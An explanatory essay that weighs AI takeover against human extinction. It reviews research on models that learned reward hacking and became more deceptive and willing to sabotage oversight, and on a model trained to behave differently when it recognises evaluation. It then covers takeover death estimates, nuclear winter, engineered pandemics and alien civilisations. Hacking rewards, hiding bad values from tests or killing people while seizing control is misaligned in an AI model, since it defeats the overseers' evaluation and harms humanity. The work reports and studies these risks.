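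Anthropic researchers found in 2025 that models which learned to cheat during reinforcement learning could become misaligned more broadly. Results from other groups are less dramatic. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real programming problems, it became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, but it gave no misaligned answers on their main test. In the post *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), a team at AISI reported trying to reproduce Anthropic's result. A reader pointed out that misalignment was rare on all but one of the tests, and that the margins of error were wide.

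Good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of good values if the model can tell that it is being tested. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model on documents stating that it uses a certain programming style only when it is being evaluated. The model began to do so, both when the researchers told it that it was being tested and when it could infer this. The style was harmless, but a model could hide bad values in the same way.

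A calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose we start out 80% confident that a model has good values, and that it then passes ten independent tests. A good model always passes. A bad model also passes whenever it recognises the test, and otherwise half the time. If r is the chance that it recognises a test, our confidence after ten passes should be

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × [r + (1 − r) × 0.5]¹⁰)

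This is more than 99.9% if bad models never recognise tests, but only 84% if they recognise 95% of them. If they recognise all of them, we have learned nothing from the tests.

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. A chatbot asked what it would do as ruler of the world may play a tyrant because the question suggests that role. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by looking inside the model. Anthropic, for example, checks its models before release for internal signs of deception and of awareness that they are being tested.

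### From these models to one that could take over

An AI able to take over would probably have had much more reinforcement learning than the models in most of these experiments. Marks and colleagues expect that a massive increase in this training would create more room for goals that don't belong to any human-like character. They think such goals would be most likely if developers trained AIs for work unlike anything characters in books do, such as reading industrial sensors or directly running hundreds of factories. But reinforcement learning grew substantially during 2025, and they did not find that models became less human-like.

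Most of the experiments also record only a single letter or a short reply, whereas an AI in control of the world could reflect for centuries and change itself in the process. The only hint of what reflection might do is that GPT-4o's odd exchange rates seem to shrink when models reason first. That change is in the right direction, but a few paragraphs of reasoning are a poor guide to the effect of centuries of it.

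Researchers would learn far more than they have from any of these experiments if they gave a very capable model control of resources that it believed were real, and watched what it used them for. The model should have been trained mostly on long, automatically scored tasks, and it should have no user to please and plenty of time to reflect. Researchers would have to be confident that it did not recognise the test. They would also need to look especially at models that had resisted correction, because the AIs that seize power will not be typical.

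Suppose these models still spent much of what they had on giving other beings good lives. If the result raised the chance of broadly human goals in the earlier example from 5% to 30%, the expected value share would go from 0.06 to

0.30 × 0.9 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.285

Takeover would then be clearly less bad than ordinary extinction, even if others would achieve a value share of 0.1 with the space. But if the models spent everything on raising their own scores, the chance of broadly human goals might fall to 1%, and the chance of some other worthwhile activity might fall from 30% to 10%. The value share would then be 0.014, and extinction would be better unless others were very unlikely to use the space well.

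## How many people would survive, and could civilisation return?

Value shares describe what happens across the galaxies, but most people who heard about a nuclear war or an AI takeover would first want to know who would survive. Survivors also matter for the far future, because after some disasters they could rebuild civilisation and eventually settle space themselves.

### Deaths in a takeover

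Greenblatt reached his one-in-four estimate of extinction by considering three ways a takeover might kill people. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which he calls low-effort and very speculative, he also guesses that a takeover would, on average, kill about half of the people alive.

People might die in the struggle for control. An AI could release a pandemic to make victory more likely, or kill people afterwards because they still pose a slight threat. A weaker AI would probably kill more people, since it could not be confident of winning otherwise. But an AI might need human allies for a while. If industrial growth does not wipe people out, Greenblatt expects the struggle to kill about a quarter of people on average, with a 5% chance that it kills everyone.

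Industrial growth is the greater danger. An AI that covers the planet with factories might boil the oceans or take the Earth apart for materials, which would kill everyone unless the AI made an effort to protect them. Greenblatt estimates a 25% chance that industrial growth would kill a large fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance that it would kill everyone.

An AI might also kill people deliberately. Its training data contains so much about humans that it could end up with strong preferences about them, and it might alter people so much that they were no longer themselves, which Greenblatt counts as death. He estimates an 8% chance that this would cause many deaths and a 4% chance that it would cause extinction.

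The three chances of extinction add up to roughly 25%. In the other 75% of takeovers he expects about 35% of people to die, so the average is

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

Greenblatt's estimates are this low because sparing people would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources it could ever reach. The AI might spare people because it cares slightly about them, or because somebody else, such as aliens it meets later, rewards it for doing so. Greenblatt thinks there is an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motive of this kind, and an 80% chance that a small motive is enough, which gives about 70% for both. A small motive might not be enough if the AI were in a great hurry, or if several AIs were racing one another and none could risk slowing down. The AI might also neglect to spare people, as people neglect easy tasks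 that hardly matter to them.

Yudkowsky and Soares literally mean the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect a superintelligence to use the Earth's matter and energy for its own purposes and to have no need for human workers. It would also have a reason to get rid of people, because they could build a rival superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares worry that even a slightly kind AI might edit people to suit its taste. Greenblatt would count those people as dead, so Yudkowsky and Soares are in effect claiming that his 8% is much too low.

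Readers who replied to *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* disputed the inference that an AI that cares slightly about people would give up a small share of its resources to save them. One argued that someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at $0.05 buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Another, who put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10–15%, imagined an AI that loses one point for every person it kills and gains 1,000 points for every star it uses. This AI would give up at most eight million stars to save eight billion people. Greenblatt's upper limit on what saving them would take is a billionth of the 2 × 10²¹ reachable stars, or two trillion, so the AI would let everyone die if the true figure were anywhere near that limit.

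Greenblatt answered that he means an AI that would actually give up a billionth of its resources to keep humans alive, and that people often have motives of this kind. Even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. His critics replied that this is a quirk of human minds. If they are right, survival depends on how humanlike the AI's motives are. Evidence that language models' characters come from human writing somewhat favours Greenblatt, but less so if long training on automatically scored tasks replaces those characters.

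### Deaths in a nuclear war

In a nuclear war, hunger would probably kill far more people than the bombs. Smoke from burning cities could rise into the upper atmosphere and block sunlight for years, an effect called *nuclear winter*. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) cites estimates by Xia and colleagues that over two billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and over five billion after one between the United States and Russia.

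In the larger war, the explosions of 4,400 weapons kill 360 million people, and 150 million tonnes of soot rise into the upper atmosphere. Within three or four years, the world's main crops yield about 90% fewer calories. The figure of five billion assumes that countries stop trading food and that people eat half the grain they would have fed to animals. Since the model starts with 6.7 billion people, roughly a billion are still alive two years after the war. Australia does comparatively well because its wheat harvest barely shrinks.

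Other scientists expect much less soot. Ross (2025) reports in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that researchers largely agree that a lot of soot high in the atmosphere would cool the whole planet, but disagree about whether it would get that high. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies generally predict severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons generally do not. A United Nations panel expects to publish its own study in 2027.

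The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) does not settle the dispute, because each step from explosion to famine adds uncertainty. Its largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, and its committee thinks countries are more likely to use about half of their weapons than all of them. Five billion deaths is therefore better treated as a bad case than a typical one.

Some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, according to Michael Vermeer's article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. The fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to make all farmland radioactive. Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, reached this conclusion while looking for ways an AI might cause human extinction.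 They started from the hypothesis that no such way could be shown to work.

### Deaths in a pandemic

The influenza of 1918 killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population. Epidemics that Europeans brought to the Americas killed an estimated 90% of the indigenous population, but this took many decades and happened during a conquest. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible account of how a natural disease could be the main cause of human extinction, because the disease would have to reach nearly everyone and kill or sterilise nearly everyone it reached.

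Engineered diseases are more dangerous. Somebody could design a pathogen that spreads for a long time without symptoms, infecting most of humanity before anyone notices. Vermeer's team thought that a combination of pathogens could probably be made almost 100% lethal. However, a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and isolated communities would shut themselves off as soon as they heard the news. To kill everyone, an AI would have to find these communities and infect them or kill them another way.

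*Mirror bacteria* might not need such help. Many of the molecules of life could exist in two forms, like left and right gloves, and all known organisms use the same form of each. Bacteria built from the opposite forms could evade immune systems and the predators that eat bacteria. Nobody has made mirror bacteria yet, but in 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research aimed at creating them, because they might spread through the wild and infect people, animals and plants.

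Estimates of the chance of extinction from engineered disease vary widely. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites two biosecurity researchers who call it extremely low, and Toby Ord, who put it at 1 in 30 for the coming century. These estimates are mostly judgements, since no engineered pandemic of this kind has happened.

### Could a few survivors keep going?

A disaster that kills nearly everyone might end in extinction if the survivors starve. Luisa Rodriguez, a researcher who studied what might follow a collapse of civilisation, thinks this is unlikely unless the initial losses are extreme. She calls extinction within about a generation "exceedingly unlikely" if half of humanity dies in a disaster that leaves buildings and climate intact, "very unlikely" if 90% die and the climate cools sharply, and "fairly unlikely" even if 99.99% die. She thinks extinction becomes more likely than survival once the number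 of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

Survivors could live at first on what the dead had left in shops and warehouses, and use that time to learn to farm and fish. Many would already know how, since between one and two billion people are subsistence farmers. There are discouraging precedents, such as the more than a hundred men of the Franklin expedition, who died in the Arctic while the local Inuit lived well there. But for humanity to die out, every group would have to fail. If n groups each have a chance d of dying out, and their fates are independent, the chance that all of them do is

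dⁿ

If eight million people survived in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group had a 99% chance of dying out, the chance of extinction would be 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000, the chance would be 45%, but Rodriguez finds it hard to believe that a group that large would have a 99% chance of dying out.

The weak point is independence. If there is a chance c that something reaches and kills every group, the chance of extinction becomes

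c + (1 − c) × dⁿ

If c is 0.1, the chance that every group dies out is at least 10%, however many groups there are. A disease that persists in wild animals could create this shared risk. So could an AI that hunts survivors, so the calculation offers little reassurance after a takeover. Vermeer's team considered whether an AI could kill everyone with nuclear weapons, disease or changes to the climate. But an AI that already controlled the world could also use other methods, and could take centuries to kill everyone.

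### Could they rebuild?

In a second piece of research, Rodriguez imagines survivors who have lost industry and farming. Humans took about 250,000 years to reach modern technology the first time. She thinks the survivors and their descendants would be much faster, because they would have books, seeds, scrap metal and engines to take apart. Her best guess for how long recovery would take is 100 to 3,700 years, and her pessimistic range is 1,000 to 33,000 years.

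She then asks whether a natural disaster might wipe them out first. Judging by how long our genus has survived, the chance of that is at most about 1 in 870,000 a year, so the chance of lasting T years is roughly

e^(−T / 870,000)

This is 99.99% for a hundred years and 96% for 33,000 years. Rodriguez gives a range of 97% to 99.99% for recovery.

These percentages are probably too high. They assume that people would eventually rebuild if nothing killed them, but an industrial revolution has happened only once. Some historians think the Roman Empire and Song-dynasty China came close to one, while others think eighteenth-century Britain had a rare combination of coal, high wages and a culture of invention. Survivors would also have fewer easily reached natural resources than the British had. Rodriguez warns that parts of this draft, which she wrote in 2019 and 2020, are probably substantially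 wrong. She now thinks permanent stagnation is somewhat more likely than she did then, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming difficult for hundreds of thousands of years.

Bostrom's reasoning about delay implies that humanity would lose little of the far future even if recovery took 10,000 years. The people who rebuilt civilisation would have to face the dangers of nuclear weapons and AI again, but we face those dangers now too.

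### Could another species replace us?

If every human died, civilisation could return only if another intelligent species evolved. The chance of that is hard to estimate because humans are the only species we know of that has built a technological civilisation, and because anyone who asks the question must belong to an intelligent species, however rare such species are.

The pessimistic case rests on *hard steps*, very unlikely stages in the evolution of intelligence. The British scientist Andrew Watson proposed four: the first bacteria, complex cells, organisms with specialised cells, and intelligent beings with language. He argued that each had at most a 10% chance of happening over four billion years, so the chance of all four was at most 0.1⁴, or 0.01%. Less time remains than has already passed, because the Sun is slowly brightening, as Universe Today explains, and according to Watson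 the Earth will stay habitable for only about another billion years.

Yet a pandemic that killed only humans would not undo the first three steps. The forests would still be full of animals with complex cells and large brains, and only the last step would have to happen again. If that step has a 10% chance in four billion years, and the chance is spread evenly over time, it has a 2.6% chance in the one billion that remain. Someone more hopeful might start from the six million years or so that separate us from our last common ancestor with chimpanzees. If τ is the average wait for a new intelligent species, the chance that one appears within T years is

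1 − e^(−T/τ)

If T is a billion years, this is practically certain when τ is six million years, 63% likely when τ is a billion and about 10% likely when τ is ten billion. Our own history is weak evidence about which τ is right. The change took six million years in the one lineage where we know it happened, but many other clever animals have existed for longer without building anything like a city.

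In *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024), Mills, Macalady and colleagues doubt that there were any hard steps. They suggest that for most of Earth's history, its surface was unsuitable for humans and for some of the stages that led to them. Each stage may have followed fairly quickly once conditions allowed, so humans arrived "on time" rather than by a fluke. The air and oceans would still be suitable for complex life after a pandemic. Popular Science's *New theory ups the odds that intelligent aliens exist* reports that, on this theory, another intelligent species could readily emerge if we went extinct.

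According to an article in The Conversation, evolution has produced many traits several times over, but the adaptations that mattered most for human intelligence seem to be among the least repeatable. This is a reason to doubt that such intelligence would evolve again. The research described in *An astronomer calculated that Earth's intelligent life is probably 'rare'* also suggests that intelligence would seldom evolve if the Earth's history ran again. But that research is about starting again from a newly cooled planet, so it is much stronger evidence about other worlds than about an Earth that still has apes, crows and octopuses.

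Whether another civilisation could evolve also depends on the cause of extinction. A nuclear winter severe enough to kill every human would probably kill most large animals too, and mirror bacteria might destroy whole ecosystems. About 66 million years passed between the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs and the first cities. If some animals with the right potential survived, a similar recovery would take only a fifteenth of the remaining billion years.

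### What an AI in control could prevent

Far more people might survive a takeover than a nuclear war, and they might have electricity, hospitals and schools. They could still be unable to regain control of their future. Survivors of a war lack tools and knowledge, which they can acquire over time, whereas survivors of a takeover face a ruler that is more capable than they are and can stop any attempt to build a rival. That ruler could also keep a new intelligent species from developing.

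Recovery is possible if the AI breaks down. Vermeer notes that to kill everyone, an AI would have to be able to run without human help, because it would need to pursue the last survivors after society had collapsed. If it killed most of humanity before it could maintain its own power stations, it would soon stop working, and the survivors could rebuild as they might after a pandemic.

Suppose a major nuclear war has a 1% chance of causing extinction. If it doesn't, the survivors have a 95% chance of rebuilding, and their civilisation would be worth as much as ours. Suppose also that a pandemic kills everyone. If a new species then evolved, it would have a 50% chance of settling space, and it would achieve a value share of 0.3 if it settled space. These figures are invented and leave out aliens. The value share for takeover comes from the earlier example.

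| Disaster | Calculation | Value share |
|---|---|---|
| Major nuclear war | 0.99 × 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Pandemic that kills everyone, with a 60% chance of a new species | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 | 0.09 |
| AI takeover | From the earlier example | 0.06 |
| Pandemic that kills everyone, with a 3% chance of a new species | 0.03 × 0.5 × 0.3 | 0.0045 |

The nuclear war could easily kill more people than the takeover. About 80% of humanity dies in Xia and colleagues' worst case, while half dies in Greenblatt's average takeover. In that case, the war would be worse by number of deaths, but takeover is much worse for the far future because people can recover from the war.

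Nearly every plausible nuclear war or pandemic belongs in the first row of the table. So even if takeover is worse than nuclear war, it may not be worse than extinction. The comparison with extinction is much closer, and with these figures the answer depends on whether a new species is likely to evolve.

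## Would other civilisations use the space humanity leaves?

The displacement argument depends on q, the chance that others would use the galaxies humanity left behind. Published estimates of how much of that space others would use range from almost none to nearly all. The estimates rely on much the same astronomy and differ mainly because of different inferences from the fact that we exist and have seen nobody else.

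### The empty sky

In 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos, "Where are they?", referring to extraterrestrials. Our galaxy has hundreds of billions of stars, but most estimates suggest a civilisation could settle all of it in around ten million years, less than a thousandth of the galaxy's age. If even a few such civilisations had arisen before ours, one of them should be here by now. The conflict between that expectation and the lack of any sign of them is called the *Fermi paradox*.

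Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argued that the expectation of other civilisations comes from a mistake in how researchers usually estimate their number. Researchers multiply several factors, such as the share of stars with planets and the share of those planets on which life begins, and tend to use a single best guess for each factor, as if they knew it exactly.

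Suppose nine factors determine whether a star has a civilisation, and each could be anything from 0 to 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the product is one in a billion. With these guesses, a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But when Sandberg and colleagues let each factor vary at random across its range, the galaxy was empty 21% of the time, because several factors can easily be low at once, which makes civilisations very rare.

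The real uncertainty is far greater, because nobody knows how often life arises from lifeless chemistry. Sandberg and colleagues gave that rate a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, so it could easily be 10⁵⁰ times lower than their middle estimate. Although that estimate generously assumed that life starts once on each habitable planet, they found a 52% chance that we are alone in our galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

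Those figures do not account for our failure to find any sign of other civilisations. The lack of radio signals from nearby stars hardly changes them. But if civilisations can settle other stars, the fact that none has come here is much stronger evidence that we are alone. Depending on the evidence used, the chance that we are alone in the galaxy rises to between 53% and 99.6%, and the chance that we are alone in the observable universe rises to between 39% and 85%.

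Displacement only concerns civilisations that can settle space, so the highest figures are the relevant ones. If there is an 85% chance that we are alone in the observable universe, q is at most about 15%, leaving aside any new species on Earth. It is probably lower, because in some of the remaining cases the aliens would live too far away to use the space we leave.

### Learning from our own existence

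This calculation doesn't count life's emergence on Earth as evidence that life is common, because anyone who asks how common life is must live somewhere it emerged.

The *self-indication assumption* gives a different answer. It tells us to reason as if we were picked at random from all possible observers, so it favours universes that contain more observers like us:

P(universe | our evidence) ∝ P(universe) × number of observers in it with our evidence

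Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin and puts one person in a sealed room if it lands heads, or a hundred people in separate sealed rooms if tails. You wake up in one of the rooms. Under the self-indication assumption, tails is a hundred times as likely as heads, because there would be a hundred people in your position instead of one. Others say you have learned nothing about the coin, since somebody would have woken up either way, so the chance of tails is still 50%.

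In 2019 the researcher Lukas Finnveden applied the assumption to aliens. In one example, Finnveden compares three hypotheses, in which a civilisation appears once in every 10¹⁰, 10²⁰ or 10³⁰ stars. The observable universe has about 10²² stars. In the table, the three hypotheses start out equally likely, and the 10% figure is invented.

| Stars per civilisation | Expected civilisations in the observable universe | Relative number of observers like us | Chance that nobody has reached us | Final weight |
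|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁰ | 10¹² | 10²⁰ | Almost zero | Almost zero |
| 10²⁰ | 100 | 10¹⁰ | 10% | 10⁹ |
| 10³⁰ | 10⁻⁸ | 1 | Almost 100% | 1 |

The empty sky rules out the first hypothesis. Even if only one in a billion of those trillion civilisations could have settled our galaxy, we would expect a thousand arrivals, and the chance of none would be e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. An empty sky is about equally likely under the other two hypotheses, but the self-indication assumption favours the second by ten billion to one. The assumption therefore favours a universe about as crowded as it can be without another civilisation having already reached us.

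### Finnveden's simulation

Finnveden then replaced the three hypotheses with a continuous range. Let f be the fraction of Earth-like planets that produce a civilisation able to spread between galaxies. If probes travel at 80% of the speed of light, settlers from about N = 1.7 × 10¹⁶ such planets could have reached the Milky Way by now. The chance that none of them did is

(1 − f)ᴺ ≈ e^(−fN)

The self-indication assumption multiplies this by the number of observers like us, which is roughly proportional to f. If no value of f was much more likely than another to begin with, the final weight is proportional to

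f × e^(−fN)

This is largest at f = 1/N, or about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷, very close to Finnveden's peak. At that value, one civilisation on average would have reached us already, and the chance that none has is 37%. The answer hardly depends on the starting estimate for the origin of life, for which Finnveden deliberately chose a pessimistic value, with life typically arising on one planet in 10¹⁰⁰.

Finnveden simulated a sphere of about 400 billion galaxies, represented by 100,000 points, from the Big Bang until the universe was about 60 billion years old. Civilisations appeared at random and spread at 80% of the speed of light. For each point, Finnveden compared when other civilisations would arrive with when probes from Earth would.

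In the simulation, other civilisations had on average already taken 95% of the reachable universe before anything from Earth arrived. In the main version, they would eventually have settled 64% of the remaining 5% if Earth had sent nobody. Finnveden rounds this up to around 70% in the summary.

Only the 70% matters for comparing takeover with ordinary extinction. Take a hundred average galaxies within our reach. Aliens get to 95 of them first, whether a pandemic has killed everyone or an AI has taken over. The AI would get the other five. After a pandemic, aliens would eventually settle 3.5 of those five, and 1.5 would stay empty. So q is 3.5 ÷ 5, or 0.7. The 95% makes the future of anything from Earth smaller, but people in control would also have had only five galaxies, so it does not change the value shares. (All this assumes that whoever arrives first keeps the galaxy.)

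The estimate that 30% of the space would stay empty reflects the possibility that civilisations are rare. At Finnveden's median value of f, probes from Earth are first to only 0.5% of the reachable universe, and other civilisations would eventually take almost all of that if humanity left it. If civilisations are rarer, Earth would get far more space, and much of it would otherwise stay empty. These cases are less likely, but they account for a large part of the galaxies that anyone from Earth can expect to get.

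Different assumptions change the figure less than one might expect. If probes are ten times as fast, a thousand times as many planets could have sent somebody here by now. Since nobody has come, f must be about a thousand times lower, and the two changes cancel. The share that others would take fell to 49% when habitable planets formed early and civilisations developed quickly on them, and rose to 81% when both happened late. Finnveden gave an overall range of 30% to 95%. The main uncertainties he named were whether intergalactic travel is possible and the timing of life.

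### Grabby aliens

The economist Robin Hanson and three colleagues also concluded that the universe is filling up, but from a different starting point. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, asked why we have appeared so early. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, some of them roughly two thousand times longer. If evolution has to pass n hard steps, the chance that a planet completes them all in time T is proportional to

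Tⁿ

If a civilisation takes six hard steps to evolve, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as Earth is a million times as likely to produce one. We should therefore expect most civilisations to appear in the distant future, around small, long-lived stars. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99% should appear after today, unless it is both true that there are fewer than three hard steps and that no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

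Their explanation is that civilisations like ours can only appear before "grabby" civilisations fill the universe. Grabby civilisations spread at a steady high speed, visibly change the space they occupy, and prevent new civilisations like ours from arising there. Any civilisation that sees an empty sky must therefore have appeared early.

The model's three parameters are the number of hard steps, how often grabby civilisations appear and how fast they spread. Hanson and colleagues estimate the number of hard steps from the history of life on Earth, and how often grabby civilisations appear from the date when we appeared. The speed must be high, because slow expansion would leave huge altered regions visible in our sky, and we see none. Civilisations that spread at nearly the speed of light arrive soon after the first light from their expansion, so there is little time to see them coming.

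On these assumptions, grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe, and each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Our descendants could meet a grabby civilisation in 200 million to two billion years. If a pandemic wiped out humanity, other civilisations would use nearly all the galaxies we would have settled, and q would be close to 1.

The argument is weaker if there were no hard steps, as Mills and colleagues suggest may be the case, because we would then not be surprisingly early. We would also not look very early if small stars cannot support complex life. They might not, because many of their planets always keep the same side facing the star and are exposed to violent flares. Hanson and colleagues reply that life need not follow the Earth's path, and that worlds covered by ocean would escape most of these problems.

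### Rival rules

Tristan Cook tested the deadline argument in *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2022) by running one model of the universe with several rules for reasoning from our existence. The main rival to the self-indication assumption is the *self-sampling assumption*, under which we reason as if we were picked at random from the observers who actually exist in a chosen group.

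In the example of the sealed rooms, suppose the rooms are numbered and you are in room 1. After heads, everyone in the experiment is in room 1, but after tails only one person in a hundred is. The self-sampling assumption therefore favours heads by a hundred to one. In general, it favours universes in which our situation is typical.

Hanson and colleagues implicitly use this rule. A deadline makes us typical because it stops later civilisations from appearing. But we would also be typical if planets around long-lived stars could not support advanced life. Cook found that the self-sampling assumption generally supports this second explanation, which does not require aliens, over the first.

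| Rule | Chance that we are alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|
| Self-indication assumption | Less than 0.1% |
| Self-sampling assumption, comparing us with civilisations that have not yet spread | 85% (64–92% with other starting estimates) |

Cook therefore failed to reproduce the conclusion that grabby aliens are in our future. The difference comes partly from how each study estimates the number of hard steps. Cook says that Hanson and colleagues compare the Earth only with planets that are habitable for about as long when they estimate this number, but compare us with all advanced life when they say that we are early. Many hard steps and long-lived habitable planets together make us look early, but in Cook's model, our appearance on a short-lived planet is evidence against that combination.

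Astronomers could partly settle this by finding out whether planets around red dwarfs, the smallest and longest-lived stars, can support advanced life. If they can, the self-sampling assumption would favour a crowded universe, as the self-indication assumption does whatever astronomers find. Waiting for aliens to appear would not help. In one possible universe that fits our evidence well under both assumptions, the chance that light from a grabby civilisation first reaches us in the next hundred years is about one in twenty million.

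### Riché's 84%

A post in Riché's *Evaluating the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis* (2025) estimates that other civilisations would recover at least 84% of the resources that a spacefaring civilisation from Earth would have used. Riché read this figure off a graph of Cook's results. A more cautious estimate based on Finnveden's simulation is 64%.

Both figures depend on a theory of how to make decisions. According to *causal decision theory*, you should consider only what your action causes. According to *evidential decision theory*, you should also consider what your action tells you about the rest of the world. In a large enough universe, there may be exact copies of you on exact copies of the Earth. If you decide to fund pandemic prevention, you learn that all your copies have decided the same, although you cannot affect them.

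Someone who also counts the decisions of their copies has a reason to act as if civilisations are common. If a crowded universe contains ten billion times as many copies of us as a nearly empty one, the same choice is made ten billion times as often there. Finnveden prefers a view of this kind, *anthropic decision theory*, to the self-indication assumption. Both views lead to the same actions for someone who wants the greatest total value, because anthropic decision theory multiplies the importance of a crowded universe by the same factor that the self-indication assumption applies to its probability.

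Riché assumed only that we should count our exact copies. For someone who counts only the direct effects of their own actions, Riché puts the share that others would recover at 50% or less with Cook's starting estimates and 1% or less with Finnveden's.

So the 84% is not necessarily a probability. If you accept the self-indication assumption, you can treat it as the share you should expect others to take. If you reject that assumption but care about your copies' choices, you can use it to choose for all the copies of Earth together. In that case, though, it isn't an estimate of how likely aliens are to come to the galaxies around our own Earth, which you need to judge which disaster would be worse here. For that, you would have to go back to an estimate like the one by Sandberg and colleagues.

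An average utilitarian, who wants the highest average welfare rather than the greatest total, would reach almost the opposite conclusion even when counting copies. In a crowded universe, one civilisation can hardly change the average, so our choices matter most if we are alone. Cook's model gives 89% of the weight to that case.

### How far to trust the crowded universe

The self-indication assumption is the weakest part of the case for a crowded universe. Its critics use a thought experiment, the Presumptuous Philosopher, in which a philosopher keeps betting that the universe is full of observers and goes deeply into debt as experimental evidence against this accumulates. Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, derived striking results from the assumption but still called it the weakest link in the argument.

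*Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (Olson and Ord, 2022) gives another example. Suppose two equally convincing lectures leave you thinking that the fastest practical spacecraft are equally likely to travel at 10% or 90% of the speed of light. By the self-indication assumption, you should now be 99.9% sure of the slower speed, even though you have learned no more about engineering, because slow aliens would have left far more room for civilisations like ours to appear. If you then searched 30% of the sky and found no expanding civilisations, your confidence in the slower speed should fall to 73%.

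This is a serious objection, but the self-sampling assumption gives odd results too. In one of Cook's tests, the starting estimate gave a 0.3% chance that no planet stays habitable for more than ten billion years. Applying the self-sampling assumption raised that chance to 55%, without any new observations of planets. The results also depend on which group of observers we compare ourselves to, and there is no agreed way to choose that group.

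Somebody who can't decide between the rules could split the difference. With equal confidence in a rule that makes q 0.7 and in one that makes it 0.1, the result is

0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4

Travel between galaxies might also be impossible. Olson thinks the step from interstellar to intergalactic travel is small, since the main difference is the length of the journey, but nobody has built a machine that can do either. If intergalactic travel is impossible, an AI from Earth could displace other civilisations only within the Milky Way. The self-indication assumption makes it more likely that civilisations like ours never spread, because many more of them could then exist without disturbing one another. Finnveden set aside scenarios in which almost no civilisations spread. That is reasonable when calculating q, since an AI from Earth probably wouldn't spread in those scenarios either, but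 the possibility of these scenarios makes displacement matter less overall.

If travel is possible but slow, much more of the universe may stay empty. Suppose astronomers search the whole sky and find no expanding civilisations. With v as the speed of expansion relative to light, Olson's formula for the share of the universe that nobody ever settles, using the self-indication assumption, is

1,268 / (1,268 + 207,986 × v³)

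The two numbers measure how much opportunity such civilisations have had to spread by now, and how much they will have had by the end of time. At 80% of the speed of light, about 1% of the universe stays empty, and at half the speed of light about 5% does. At a tenth of the speed of light, it is 86%. (These shares refer to the whole universe, not just to the galaxies that an AI from Earth would reach first, so they cannot simply replace Finnveden's 30%.)

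Aliens may have spread without our noticing. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) points out that an empty sky is evidence against conspicuous civilisations, but does not rule out machines that expand quietly. Hanson and colleagues accept that their estimate of how fast aliens expand could be too high if the changes aliens make are hard to see. Finnveden's result hardly depends on how visible aliens are, because it assumes only that none have reached our galaxy.

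Civilisations that set out later also reach less, because the expansion of space keeps carrying galaxies out of range. According to Finnveden, a civilisation that set out five billion years ago could reach 2.7 times the volume that we can, while one that sets out ten billion years from now will reach only 15% of our volume. Those figures imply that the reachable volume shrinks by nearly a fifth every billion years. A new species on Earth that took half a billion years to evolve could still reach about 90% of what we can.

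The simulation already includes this effect for aliens, but it subtracts nothing for stars that burn out before the aliens arrive. Riché suggests that in some parts of the universe, other civilisations might arrive tens of billions of years after humanity would have, and a star like the Sun lasts only about ten billion. But stars may not be an advanced civilisation's main source of energy. Riché roughly estimates that such losses would lower the 84% to about 79%.

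None of the estimates in the next table includes the chance that a new species on Earth would settle the galaxies. Including it would raise q. The Sandberg and self-sampling figures for q are upper limits inferred from the chance that we are alone.

| Estimate | Main assumption | Published result | What it implies for q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and colleagues | Our existence is no evidence that life is common, and civilisations can settle space | 85% chance that we are alone in the observable universe | At most about 0.15 |
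| Cook, self-sampling | We are a random pick from civilisations that have not yet spread | 85% chance that we are alone in the observable universe | At most about 0.15 |
| Finnveden | Self-indication assumption, or counting our copies' choices | Others would take around 70% of the galaxies that Earth would reach first | 0.7, with a range of 0.3 to 0.95 |
| Riché, using Cook's model | Counting our exact copies' choices | Others would recover at least 84% of Earth's resources in space | 0.84 as a guide to action, and as an expected share only with the self-indication assumption |
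| Riché, direct effects only | Ignoring our copies' choices | Others would recover at most 1% or 50%, depending on the starting estimates | At most 0.01 or 0.5 |
| Hanson and colleagues | We appeared early because grabby civilisations are filling the universe | We could meet others in 200 million to two billion years | Close to 1 |

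## Would aliens use the space better, and would an AI harm them?

The displacement argument works only if aliens would make better use of the galaxies humanity left behind than a misaligned AI from Earth would. Aliens could take every one of those galaxies and fill them with something worthless, such as paperclips, or terrible, such as torture chambers. Nobody has observed an alien, so any estimate of s, the value share of what they would do there, comes from reasoning about how minds and societies develop.

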